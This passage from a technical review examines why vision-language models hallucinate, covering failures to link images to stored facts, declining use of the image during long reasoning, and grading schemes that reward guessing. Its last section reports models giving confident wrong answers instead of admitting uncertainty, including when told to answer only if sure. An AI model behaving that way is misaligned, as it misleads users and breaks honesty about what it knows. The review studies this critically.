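Eleven of the fourteen models did worse with the picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost two or three points, which could be chance in a sample of 1,000. The four LLaVA models lost 11 to 18 points. Pixtral-Large lost 12 points despite its 124 billion parameters, so size alone does not remove the problem.

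The result depends heavily on the test. GPT-4o lost four points here, but in the experiment by Ashok and colleagues every model's accuracy fell by more than half. The stricter filters and the pictures, some of which are tiny, probably explain part of that difference.

Comparing a model with its original backbone can mislead, because multimodal training changes the backbone's weights. The model could lose or learn facts in training without any change in how well it links pictures to names. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for example, may have beaten its backbone because it learned new facts. But Cohen and colleagues gave the same model both versions of each question, and LLaVA-1.5-7B still lost almost 18 points, so forgetting cannot be the main explanation for that drop.

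### Tracing the failure inside the models

Venhoff and colleagues then examined five models more closely: three LLaVA models with large losses, and Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had lost little or nothing. They began with attribution patching, a method for estimating how much each part of a network contributes to an answer. For each model and backbone, they took 100 questions that it had answered correctly and went through four steps:

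1. They ran the model normally and recorded its probabilities for the next token, p.
2. They ran it again after adding random noise to the vectors that identify the subject, and recorded the new probabilities, p′. In a backbone, these are the vectors of the name. In a vision-language model, they are the visual tokens.
3. They measured how far the prediction had moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence L = Σ p log(p / p′), which is zero when the two predictions are the same.
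4. For the output h of each MLP and each attention part, they calculated the score |Σ (∂L/∂h) × (h_normal − h_noisy)|, summing over the components of h.

The gradient ∂L/∂h measures how strongly a small change in that output would affect the prediction, and the difference in brackets is how much the noise changed the output. A high score means restoring the normal output should noticeably change the prediction.

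All the backbones had two important sites, one in the early layers at the name and one in the middle-to-late layers at the end of the prompt. When the models worked from a picture, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL had the same two sites, but the LLaVA models had only the later one. The LLaVA models had answered these questions correctly, so they can evidently reach some facts without the early site, though by a less reliable route.

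The researchers used activation patching to test whether restoring the missing computation corrects mistakes. For each LLaVA model, they took 100 questions that it got wrong and its backbone got right. They gave the backbone the name and saved the outputs of its early MLPs at the name's tokens. A picture has no name tokens, so they searched the LLaVA model's sequence for the position where inserting these outputs would most favour the backbone's answer. They then inserted the outputs there and had the model answer again.

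This recovered 35% of the lost accuracy on average, compared with 16% when they chose the position at random. They also tried back-patching, which copies the visual tokens' own vectors from later layers into earlier ones, so that a subject the model recognised late can still go through the layers it missed. Back-patching recovered 13%.

So the early MLP outputs contain something that the LLaVA models lack, but 35% is generous. The search for a position favoured the backbone's answer, which was always correct on these questions, and the researchers reported the best of several ranges of layers. The inserted outputs may also have already contained "Argentina", in which case the experiment supplied the fact itself and not just an earlier recognition of the glacier. Back-patching adds nothing from outside, so it tests more directly whether recognition comes too late. It did no better than inserting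 the backbone's outputs at random.

In the last of these experiments, Venhoff and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read one piece of information from a model's internal vectors. They took 2,500 images from 50 ImageNet categories, with a question about each image. At every layer, they averaged the vectors of the question's tokens, trained a probe on a fifth of the data to predict the category, and tested it on the rest. The probes did poorly until the middle-to-late layers in the LLaVA models, but did well from the start in Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL. This fits the theory, although a probe's success shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Telling 50 categories apart is also much easier than identifying a particular glacier.

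Ashok and colleagues trained a probe on vectors from layer 20 of one LLaVA model to predict whether the model was about to fail at linking. The probe's accuracy ranged from 92.55% on landmarks to 99.34% on digits. Always predicting the more common outcome would have scored 52.8% and 81.46%, respectively. Each question came with five pictures, so if the same question was in both the training and the test data, the probe may partly have learned which questions the model fails on.

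On OK-VQA, a set of general-knowledge questions about everyday photographs, the probe's accuracy dropped to 64.32%, compared with 51.34% for always predicting the more common outcome. Some drop was likely, because many mistakes on OK-VQA have other causes. The probe was still useful for deciding when the model should decline to answer. It let the model answer 66.6% of the questions, up from 58.0% with a rule based on the probability the model assigned to its answer, and the share of wrong answers fell from 42.1% to 39.2%.

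### Whether lateness explains the gap

If late recognition causes the errors, a model should lose less accuracy on subjects that it recognises early. Cohen and colleagues tested this in two versions of LLaVA-MORE. They froze the visual tokens' vectors at one of the first five layers and checked whether the model could still name the subject. For subjects it could still name, using a picture lowered accuracy by 18.2 points in one version and 18.3 in the other. For the rest, it lowered accuracy by 15.4 and 17.0 points, so early recognition did not reduce the loss. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the subject's identity may be present in the visual tokens early on, but that attention does not pass it to the question's tokens in time.

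Nikankin and colleagues tried back-patching on five tasks in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma 3 12B. It closed about 32% of the average performance gap between pictures and text, but most of the benefit came from tasks such as counting and judging the mood of a scene. Factual recall improved by only 0.3, 2.4 and 1.8 points. They think models may need to process the question's tokens better to identify what the picture shows.

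The best recent evidence for late recognition comes from a different kind of error. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave models a false statement, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, and then asked where it is. They referred to the subject either by name or with a picture, and used only subjects that the model could name and facts that it could recall whichever way the subject was presented. Models tended to follow the false statement when given the name, but more often answered from memory when given the picture. When asked where buildings are, Gemma 3 12B answered from memory in 2% of cases with the name and 83% with the picture.

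Their explanation also depends on timing. When the question contains the tower's name, attention in the early layers connects it to the false statement and suppresses the MLPs that would otherwise add "Paris". When the tower appears in an image, the model takes longer to identify it, so the suppression comes too late. Back-patching brought the answers for images close to those the models gave with names, which is much stronger evidence for a timing problem than back-patching provided in the case of factual recall.

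This complicates Venhoff and colleagues' account. In their study, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B seemed to recognise subjects early, yet Paraselli and colleagues found signs of delay in both. Both models still recalled the facts correctly from the pictures when there was no false statement, so a model can be slow to resolve a picture and still recall the fact.

Models also may not take the two steps strictly in order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, studied text-only models answering questions that join up to four facts. With three or four facts, the researchers could sometimes read the final answer from an earlier layer than the intermediate names it depends on. They propose that the early layers recall many related facts at once and later attention selects among them. They did not see this reversal in two-step questions, like the one about the glacier, so it is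 only a mild objection here.

Together, these experiments show that a gap exists and that LLaVA models do not use the early lookup the way their backbones do. The delay in forming the name is plausibly part of the reason, but timing accounts for only a small part of the lost accuracy in the tests that isolate it.

### Writing the name down

A chain of thought can get around the delay. Once the model has written "Perito Moreno Glacier", the name's word vectors go through every layer, including the early MLPs that look up facts. Writing the name puts what the model has already recognised into a form that its lookup can use, without adding new information.

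Venhoff and colleagues repeated their benchmark, prompting the models to describe the image, identify the subject, recall some background and then answer. They gave the backbones a similar prompt that already included the subject's name.

| Model | Picture: before → after (%) | Name in text: before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 56 → 71 | 68 → 72 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 → 43 | 30 → 35 |
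| Pixtral-12B | 36 → 48 | 41 → 45 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46 → 57 | 46 → 53 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 28 → 37 | 44 → 45 |
| GPT-4o | 73 → 79 | 77 → 79 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 23 → 28 | 41 → 46 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 19 → 18 | 30 → 35 |

Pixtral-Large nearly matched its backbone, and LLaVA-1.5-13B closed about half of the gap with its own. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score fell by a point, and Venhoff and colleagues note that its answers often became less structured when it had to reason first.

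Across all fourteen models, the average gain was about 7.8 points with pictures and 3.9 points with names. The backbones already had the name, so their gain must come from something else, such as recalling background information before answering. If that benefit is equally large with pictures, writing the name down can explain only about half of the gain with pictures.

Even that claim may be too strong. Qwen2.5-VL-7B started two points behind its backbone, but it gained 15 points and finished eight ahead. Gemma 3 27B started with no gap and still gained 11 points. Linking failure, as the benchmark measures it, cannot explain gains this large. The picture prompt asked for a description and a slightly longer explanation, so these models may have benefited from visual clues or from writing more.

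Paraselli and colleagues also asked models to identify the subject before reasoning. Writing the name did not make a picture equivalent to text. The difference in how the models treated the false statements in the two cases stayed at about 27 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 31 in Ministral 3 8B. It fell from 27 to 16 points in Gemma 3 12B, but mainly because that model began to answer from memory more often when it had the name.

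Ashok and colleagues argue against relying on written descriptions as a remedy. The extra text adds computation to every answer, and in a crowded scene the model may leave out the thing the question is about. They propose, but did not test, training the adapter on factual questions about the things in images as well as on captions, so that an image can trigger the lookup directly.

### Newer models and pictures they cannot name

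Venhoff and colleagues' benchmark discards questions where the model cannot name what it sees, so it does not measure those failures. For Pixtral-12B, this removed about 24% of the examples. The researchers looked at 100 of them and found that most of the errors were names that were too vague or slightly different from the expected one. Some were confusions, such as taking one ship for another, and writing the name down cannot correct those.

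The problem may also shrink with more training on images. Venhoff and colleagues credit Qwen2.5-VL's good results to its training on more than four trillion tokens of multimodal data, far more than the LLaVA models had. But early multimodal training doesn't always prevent the loss. Both Gemma 3 models are natively multimodal and lost nothing, but so are GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, which each lost four points.

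*VISTA-Bench* (2026) presents the same question either as text or as a picture of that text. Using the picture lowered the overall score by 25.5 points for LLaVA-OneVision-7B but only 2.7 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Other recent models still had trouble when knowledge was involved. Ovis2.5-9B, for example, lost one point on perception but 15.7 on multimodal knowledge.

Newer models still answer questions about less familiar subjects much better from text than from pictures. Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, tested 1,090 cultural concepts, including the nadaswaram, a South Indian wind instrument. GPT-5.2 scored 67.7% on factual questions that named the concept and 40.2% when a picture replaced the name. They conclude that models have the knowledge but cannot reach it from images. But they included pictures that the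 model could not name, and GPT-5.2 scored only 44.6% on naming, so much of the gap could be missing visual knowledge. A comparison of model sizes also suggests this. Between the 4-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, the score for describing a concept from its name rose from 56.2% to 77.4%, while the score for naming it from a picture rose only from 34.6% to 36.3%.

In the same study, Nikandrou and colleagues ran an experiment closer to linking failure. They took concepts a model had failed to recognise and edited the model to produce the right name. The edits reliably fixed the naming, but the models still did poorly on factual questions about the same pictures. Such an edit may create a shallower association than ordinary training does. Still, a model that can name the nadaswaram in a photograph does not automatically connect the photograph with what it learned about nadaswarams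 from text.

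## The view that the model neglects the image, more so as it reasons longer

A model can have the knowledge a question requires, be able to retrieve it from a picture, and still answer incorrectly because it follows the language prior instead of the image. For example, it might describe a red tour boat in a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier when the lake is empty. It has learned what boats and open water look like, but the picture had too little influence on the word "boat". Several research groups argue that long chains of thought make this worse, because everything the model writes adds to the text that influences its next words.

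This view predicts that looking at the image again will help, whereas the missing-knowledge view does not. The model could correct its mistake about the boat by looking at the lake again, but no amount of looking at the glacier can give it a name it never learned.

### How text outweighs the picture

The language prior at each step is the probability of the next token given only the question q and the earlier tokens, p(yₜ | q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁). With the image I included, the probability is p(yₜ | I, q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁). When the two probabilities are nearly equal, the image contributed almost nothing to the choice of token.

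Some priors come from things that often occur together. Captions that mention a fork often mention a knife too, so a model trained to predict captions makes fewer mistakes if it gives "knife" a high probability after "fork". This causes an error only when the image shows a fork without a knife. Other priors build up within the reply. If a description of the glacier already contains "tourists wait at the pier", a boat becomes a likely next object whatever the lake looks like. Once the model has written "boat", it may go on to describe the boat's passengers and colour.

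*Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) scored how much each token in a model's output depended on the image. Only a small share depended on it strongly, and the invented things in captions seemed to come mainly from the language prior. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) tested two older models on everyday photographs and found that dependence on the image also weakens as a reply goes on. The average dependence score fell from 0.39 in the first half of the output to 0.07 in the second for LLaVA, and from 1.13 to 0.41 for Shikra. Some of that decline may be harmless, since a description can start with the main things in view and end with general remarks that need less checking against the image.

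Attention to the image declines similarly. Each token divides its attention among the earlier tokens, and researchers can measure the share that goes to the visual tokens. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) found that this share fell during long answers in every model it tested. The 30% of tokens with the lowest share were markedly more likely than the rest to be hallucinations.

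A prior can also act through an object that is in the image, leading the model to report one that is not. *Contrast Where It Matters* (2026) tested for this by covering the object that had drawn the most attention relative to its size, and comparing hallucinations with similar cases in which the model had correctly reported that something was absent. In some of the hallucinations, the model was using the image but relying on the wrong evidence. The pier in the glacier photograph could lead a model to report a boat in this way, and more attention to the pier would not help.

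### Things without names

A model can also fail to use details that its vectors preserve. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, gave models pairs of images with one marked point in the first image and four in the second, and asked which of the four matched the first. Some points were on parts with common names, such as a bicycle's pedal, and others were on parts that few people could name, such as the joint between two tubes of the frame. They also had models match common shapes, computer-generated squiggles, faces of celebrities the models could recognise, and faces of people who do not exist.

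They tested each model in three ways. It answered at once, or after a chain of thought, or the researchers bypassed its answer and compared the vectors for the marked regions directly, choosing the option whose vectors were most similar. Guessing would score 25%. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B:

| What the model had to match | Immediate answer (%) | With chain of thought (%) | Comparing vectors (%) |
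|---|---|---|---|
| Parts with names | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Parts without names | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Celebrity faces | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 |
| Unknown faces | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| Common shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Squiggles | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |

The vectors distinguished the squiggles far better than the model's answers did, and thinking lowered its accuracy by 19.4 points. Shahgir and colleagues think the model compares images by putting them into words. It can write "pedal" for two images of a pedal and match the words, but for a squiggle it writes a rough, often false description and reasons from that. When they decoded the vectors inside Gemma 3 12B into words, layer by layer, the vectors for a star produced "triangle" and "pointed" before "star", while those for part of a squiggle produced "legs".

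The table somewhat exaggerates the role of names. Squiggles resemble each other more than circles and squares do, and even the vectors did worse on them. The vector scores also come from whichever layer gave the best result. But two further experiments avoid these problems by changing the model while keeping the same squiggles.

In one experiment, the researchers taught the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B an arbitrary name for each squiggle, using tasks that never involved comparing two images. Its accuracy at matching squiggles rose from 29.0% to 86.0% when the names were ordinary words such as "cup", and to 62.8% when they were random strings such as "0QK2Z2". In the other, they trained the model directly on matching squiggles, using 1,000 pairs of images and no names. It then correctly matched new squiggles of the same complexity 98.7% of the time. It also scored 99.4% on simple mazes, a kind of shape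 absent from its training, but only 62.8% on the most complex ones.

The naming experiment partly supports the missing-knowledge view, because a model without a name for something may also compare it badly. The training on comparisons is better evidence of neglect. It taught the model nothing about mazes, so the backbone must already have been receiving the detail needed to tell mazes apart but had not learned to use it.

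### Reasoning models and the models they came from

If a model turns pictures into words and then relies on the words, a longer chain of reasoning gives it more chances to drift from the picture. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, tested this by comparing eight reasoning models, of about 3 and 7 billion parameters, with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were trained from. Every reasoning model did worse than its original on five benchmarks of perception and hallucination. Scores fell less for the models trained only by reinforcement learning than for those that had first learned to imitate written chains of thought.

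The reasoning model whose attention was examined gave less attention to the visual tokens than the original model did, especially in the deeper layers, and more to the user's instructions. Making it reason for longer increased this shift. In one example, it correctly reported a grey wall after a reasoning chain of normal length, but answered incorrectly after an extended chain, in which it also gave less attention to the image.

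Liu and colleagues controlled the length of the reasoning chains by capping the number of tokens, adding the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop, or steering the model's internal vectors. To steer, they averaged the vectors from long chains and from short chains separately at each layer and calculated the difference, d. They then added αd to the model's vectors as it wrote, with α between −0.15 and 0.15. Positive values of α made the chains longer.

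As reasoning chains got longer, performance usually rose and then fell. Mathematical questions benefited from longer chains, while questions that tested for hallucination did best with short or moderate ones. The chains were short by current standards, at no more than about 600 tokens for reasoning tasks and 300 for perception. Steering may also have changed more than length. Harder questions tend to produce longer chains, so the direction d could partly represent difficulty.

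Liu and colleagues summarise the trade-off in a measure called RH-AUC, for which they compiled 500 reasoning questions and 500 perception questions. At each length T, they record the model's reasoning score R_T and its perception score H_T, where a higher H_T means fewer hallucinations. They rescale both to run from 0 to 1, sort the n pairs from the lowest reasoning score to the highest, and calculate the area under the resulting curve:

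RH-AUC = Σᵢ (Rᵢ₊₁ − Rᵢ) × (Hᵢ₊₁ + Hᵢ) / 2, for i from 0 to n − 2.

If three reasoning lengths give (reasoning, perception) scores of (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), the area under the line joining them is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. If perception fell in a straight line from 1 to 0 as reasoning improved, the area would be 0.5. The nine models in the paper's results table ranged from 0.46, for LLM-R1-3B and R1-OneVision-7B, to 0.63, for Ocean-R1-7B.

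The measure is meant to describe the effect of length, but its formula does not include length. A model that improves its reasoning at 100 tokens and one that needs 1,000 get the same result if their pairs of scores match. The rescaling can also hide how good a model is. ThinkLite-VL-7B had the highest perception accuracy in the table, at 63.3%, but an RH-AUC of only 0.52. The measure therefore describes how a model's two abilities trade off, but gives little information about how often it hallucinates.

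Comparing a reasoning model with the model it was trained from also doesn't separate the effect of longer answers from the effect of changed weights, because training altered both. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning models did worse on both kinds of task with an empty reasoning chain than with one of normal length. If length were the whole problem, removing the chain should have restored much of the lost perception. The researchers acknowledge that the models they studied all descend from a single model and that their conclusions about training data are observational.

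### Stopping the chain early

To separate the effect of reasoning length from that of training, researchers can stop the same model at different points in the same chain. Tian, Zou and colleagues did this in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) with three 7-billion-parameter reasoning models, R1-OneVision, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1. They interrupted each chain at commas, full stops and line breaks, and asked for an immediate answer.

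Early reasoning improved accuracy on all four benchmarks. The gains then mostly levelled off on MathVerse, which has mathematics problems with diagrams, and LogicVista, which tests logic with pictures. Accuracy declined most clearly on MMStar, whose questions need close attention to the image, and HallusionBench, which includes optical illusions and misleading questions. On these two, it fell by more than two points from its peak, cancelling most of the benefit of reasoning.

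The researchers had GPT-5 classify the mistakes that Vision-R1 made with full reasoning chains: 55.23% were perception errors, such as misreading a chart, and 33.05% were logic errors. They called a mistake recoverable if Vision-R1 gave the correct answer at any earlier stopping point. Recoverable perception errors apparently made up 32.35% of all mistakes, which would mean that about 59% of perception errors were recoverable.

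That proportion is a generous estimate, because a model asked for an answer at many points has many chances to be right by luck. Tian's slides for *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* include a picture of four white cats. The model answered "six" without thinking, "five" after a full chain of reasoning, and "four" when the researchers stopped it after it had described only two of the cats. It may have perceived the number correctly and then reasoned its way to a wrong answer, or its answer may have varied between stopping points and happened to be right at this one. Tian and colleagues themselves call the measure loose. The fall in average accuracy on MMStar and HallusionBench is firmer evidence of harm, but it is only a few points.

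They also tested more directly whether the model still uses the image. They took unfinished reasoning chains from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, added a true or false statement about something visible in the picture, and had the model judge it. GPT-5 had written the statements without seeing the original question, so the chain was unlikely to contain the answer. Accuracy fell steadily as they inserted the statement later in the chain, reaching about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

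This is the study's best evidence that perception itself gets worse, because it measures what the model can report about the image and doesn't depend on interpreting its attention. But an abrupt question in the middle of a geometry proof is an odd input, and the model may handle it badly for reasons unrelated to the image. Asking an equally off-topic question about the text of the prompt would help to rule that out.

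### Where the chains go wrong

A false statement early in a chain of reasoning can carry over into the answer. In *Seeing Through the Chain*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) checked the chains and final answers of MM-Eureka and R1-Onevision separately for objects that were not in the picture. When the chain mentioned such an object, most answers did too, and they did so more often than the answers of the original model without reasoning. When the chain was free of hallucination, the answer almost always was too.

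The second result is an important challenge to the claim that reasoning itself is harmful. If length alone made models neglect the image, long but accurate chains should still end in false answers fairly often. Fang and colleagues conclude that better chains would prevent most of the errors, but their data also fit the simpler explanation that easy images produce both accurate chains and accurate answers. They do not reject the neglect theory, however. On 300 photographs, they too found that reasoning models gave less attention to the image than the model they were built from.

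Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, found an even closer link in R1-Onevision-7B. Across image descriptions, the hallucination rates in the chain and the answer had a correlation above 0.96. While writing the answer, the model gave less than 4% of its attention (not counting attention to the instructions) to the image and most of the rest to its own chain. They point out that attention to the image also declines in models that do not reason, so the decline cannot fully explain what is different about reasoning models.

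Their own explanation is "divergent thinking", meaning steps where the model associates freely instead of describing what is in the image. In the glacier example, such a step might go from the pier to the tour company that probably uses it. GPT-5 labelled the steps, and three graduate students checked its labels. Divergent steps had about five times the hallucination rate of the others. The labelling may account for some of that difference, since a step that goes beyond the picture is more likely both to count as divergent and to be false.

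Qian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring*, looked for where a chain of reasoning goes wrong by measuring the model's uncertainty about each token. They used the entropy H(t) = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary, and counted a token as uncertain if H(t) was above 1. Uncertainty peaked at words such as "However" and "Therefore", which begin a new step. More than 70% of errors came immediately after these uncertain transitions, where the model hallucinated about three times as often as in ordinary description.

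Attention to the image was also low at these points, particularly in layers 11 to 20. The researchers infer that the model stops using the image when it most needs it. But a word like "However" introduces a new claim, which can be a new mistake. The pattern would look much the same if the model were uncertain because it lacked the relevant knowledge. In the glacier example, a model that lacks the knowledge of which country the glacier is in would also write "However" and then guess.

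### Whether attention shows what a model uses

Much of the case that models neglect the image depends on attention weights, which are weak evidence of what a model uses. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes a long-running dispute in language research over whether attention weights explain a model's behaviour, and cites evidence that vision-language models often attend to the right part of an image and still reason wrongly about it.

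In an example from *When Looking Is Not Enough* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2026), LLaVA-1.5 was asked whether a cricket bat was under the batter's body and wrongly answered "Yes" with a probability of 0.58. Its attention to the image was high as the error developed, and was highest at the layer that produced the wrong word. Across a set of hallucinations, an answer read from the layer with the most attention to the image was correct in only 7.7% of cases. Cao and colleagues propose using the pattern of attention across the image instead of the total. An answer read from the layer where attention varied least sharply between neighbouring patches was correct in 43% of cases.

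*Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) found almost no difference in attention between hallucinated and accurate words. It tested LaViDa-LLaDA, which drafts a whole reply and refines it over several rounds, so the result may not carry over to ordinary models, which write one token at a time.

Low attention to the image can also be a symptom of a model having already settled on its answer. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tracked models' confidence in their final answer during reasoning. Some models, often the larger ones, settled on an answer early and wrote the rest of the chain to fit it. Models that settled later tended to give the image more attention while reasoning. Little information from the image is needed to justify an answer already chosen, and increasing attention at that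 stage would come too late to affect the answer.

Deleting the image partway through a model's response is a better test of whether the model still needs it. In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2026) tested eight open models of 2 to 38 billion parameters. In all of them, attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens and then declined. They then removed every visual token from the model's memory after it had written 50, 100, 200 or 300 tokens, and let it finish.

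Qwen3-VL-32B scored 51.6% on LogicVista when it had the image throughout. Its score fell to 27.9% when the image was removed after 50 tokens, 35.5% after 100 and 46.0% after 200. The model therefore still relied heavily on the image after its attention to it had peaked, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that falling attention means the model has stopped using the image.

On HallusionBench, by contrast, deleting the image after 50 tokens lowered none of the eight models' scores by more than 1.9 points. The later deletions provide little evidence, because few answers to these questions were longer than 200 tokens. The models may have stopped using the image by the 50th token, which would fit the neglect theory, or they may have already taken what they needed from it. Each generated token has its own vectors, which can hold information from the image, and later tokens can attend to those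 vectors instead of the image. Either way, a gradual decline in attention to the image after the first 50 tokens cannot explain many of these models' errors on HallusionBench, since deleting the image entirely lowered scores so little.

That conclusion makes Tian and colleagues' explanation less likely to apply generally, though it does not directly contradict them because they tested different models. The reasoning models studied by Tian, Fang, Liu, Ma and their respective colleagues mostly have 3 or 7 billion parameters, and many come from Qwen2.5-VL. Larger models may do better. Liu and colleagues found that their larger models handled long reasoning chains better, and Sammani and Deligiannis found that larger models tended to have higher peaks of attention to the image. None of these groups varied the length of reasoning in a leading closed model. Outsiders cannot inspect attention in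 those models, but they could compare answers at different reasoning settings. The claim that longer reasoning increases visual hallucination is therefore reasonably well supported for small open models but untested for the largest models.

### Looking again

To test the prediction that a second look helps, Tian and colleagues inserted the image again at four points in the reasoning chain. The copies had a lower resolution than the original, so they gave the model no new visual information. By the argument about mutual information, any improvement had to come from better use of the information the model already had.

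Repeating the image raised average accuracy by about 1.5 points. VLAA-Thinker improved from 49.7% to 52.9% on MMStar, and Vision-R1 from 49.5% to 51.8% on HallusionBench. Inserting a sentence such as "I have to look back" helped less. The neglect theory predicts an improvement, but some of the gain may come from interrupting the chain of reasoning. Inserting an unrelated picture would test this.

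Models do not reliably look back at the image on their own. Qian and colleagues examined 63 cases in which the model had reached an uncertain turning point, and it paused to reflect in only four. When they prompted it to reflect, it corrected itself in eight of 72 cases. In one chain of reasoning, it wrote "Let me check", but its attention to the image did not recover. In the example that Tian and colleagues plotted, attention did jump when they inserted their own reminders. The two examples come from different set-ups, so they do not show when a model that writes that it will look actually does so. Neither a jump in attention nor the lack of one would show whether the model used what it saw.

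Ma and colleagues increased the image's influence on the model's output without showing the image again. They calculated how strongly each visual token supported each word in the vocabulary, then measured how scattered that support was. During steps that seemed divergent, they made words with scattered support less likely by multiplying each word's probability by e^(−αE), where E is the scatter and α sets the strength of the penalty. In GRIT-3B, a small reasoning model, the share of descriptions containing an invented object fell from 23.8% to 16.0%. The method added no facts and did not change the weights, so the model must already have had some of the information it needed to avoid inventing those objects.

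Researchers have also tried rewarding models during training for using the image. Methods that don't require retraining produce modest gains, which are largest on tasks that ask which objects are present. Vision-R1 still made most of its mistakes on HallusionBench after it was shown the image four more times. Some of these mistakes may come from a failure to use the image that repeating it doesn't fix, and others may occur because the model misreads the image however often it is shown.

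## The view that models are trained to guess when they do not know

Missing knowledge explains why a model cannot name the Perito Moreno Glacier, but not why it answers "Grey Glacier" instead of "I don't know." Hallucination also depends on whether the model guesses when it lacks the answer. A model that could name thousands of glaciers would still hallucinate if it guessed at all the others. If it instead answered "I don't know" to every question about glaciers, it would never hallucinate about them, but it would be useless.

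Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame such guessing on the way developers train and test models. For example, they asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The paper deals mostly with text, though its mathematics also covers models trained on images. It explains separately why errors arise in pretraining, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and why they persist through later training meant to make the model useful and reliable.

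### Facts that appear only once

A pretrained model imitates its training text. Biographies usually state a birthday and rarely say that the writer doesn't know it, so a model that imitates them well will give a date for almost anyone. If it never learned the right date, its answer is a guess, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how often this happens. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of a person's birthday. Then about 20% of further statements from the same sources would be about people whose birthdays the training text never mentioned, and the model should get at least roughly that share wrong. The facts that appear once are used only to estimate how much is missing, and the model may have learned many of them.

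In their theorem, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of those whose question appears only once, and m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is zero if the answers the model rates above a certain probability turn up, in total, as often as the model predicts. With 100 million examples, 364 wrong dates per person, s = 0.2 and δ = 0, the error rate is at least about 18%.

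Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model that overstated or understated those probabilities could reduce its training error by rescaling them. A model can escape the bound by being badly calibrated in this sense, for example by answering "I don't know" far more often than its training text does. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucination is inevitable only for models that have just been pretrained, contrary to the common claim that it is inevitable for all models.

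The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, where no pattern in the data reveals the answer. The name of a glacier that appears in one captioned photograph fits this description fairly well. But a picture also narrows the options. If the model has only four glaciers to choose from, m is 3, the second term is about 0.67, and the bound is almost uninformative. The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no false statements. An earlier version of the theory, from 2024, had no separate notion of truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that under that version, anything a model trained on Wikipedia writes that is not in Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it is true.

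Some mistakes have a different cause, and longer reasoning can fix them. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted one. Reasoning helps here because the question, like an arithmetic problem, contains everything needed to answer it.

### What a guess is worth

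Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage this, because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model has a probability p of being right, it scores p points on average by guessing and none by saying it doesn't know, so guessing gives a higher expected score whenever p is above zero.

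They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess is then worth

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. For the model choosing among four equally likely glaciers, three of them in Argentina, p is 0.25 for the name and 0.75 for the country.

| Confidence target t | Cost of a wrong answer | Value of guessing the name (p = 0.25) | Value of guessing the country (p = 0.75) |
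|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (usual grading) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.5 | −1.5 |

(The paper gives the cost at t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula makes it 3.)

The grading rule can change which of two models scores higher. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results on SimpleQA, a set of short, text-only factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and left about half unanswered. The older model is slightly more accurate, but if each correct answer adds a point and each wrong answer subtracts one, it scores −51 per hundred questions and its successor scores −4. On WorldVQA, GPT-5.2 likewise beats GPT-5.1 on accuracy but would score lower under this rule, at −38.6 against −34.7.

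Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks, nearly all of them text-only. Nine mark answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point rubric on which "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

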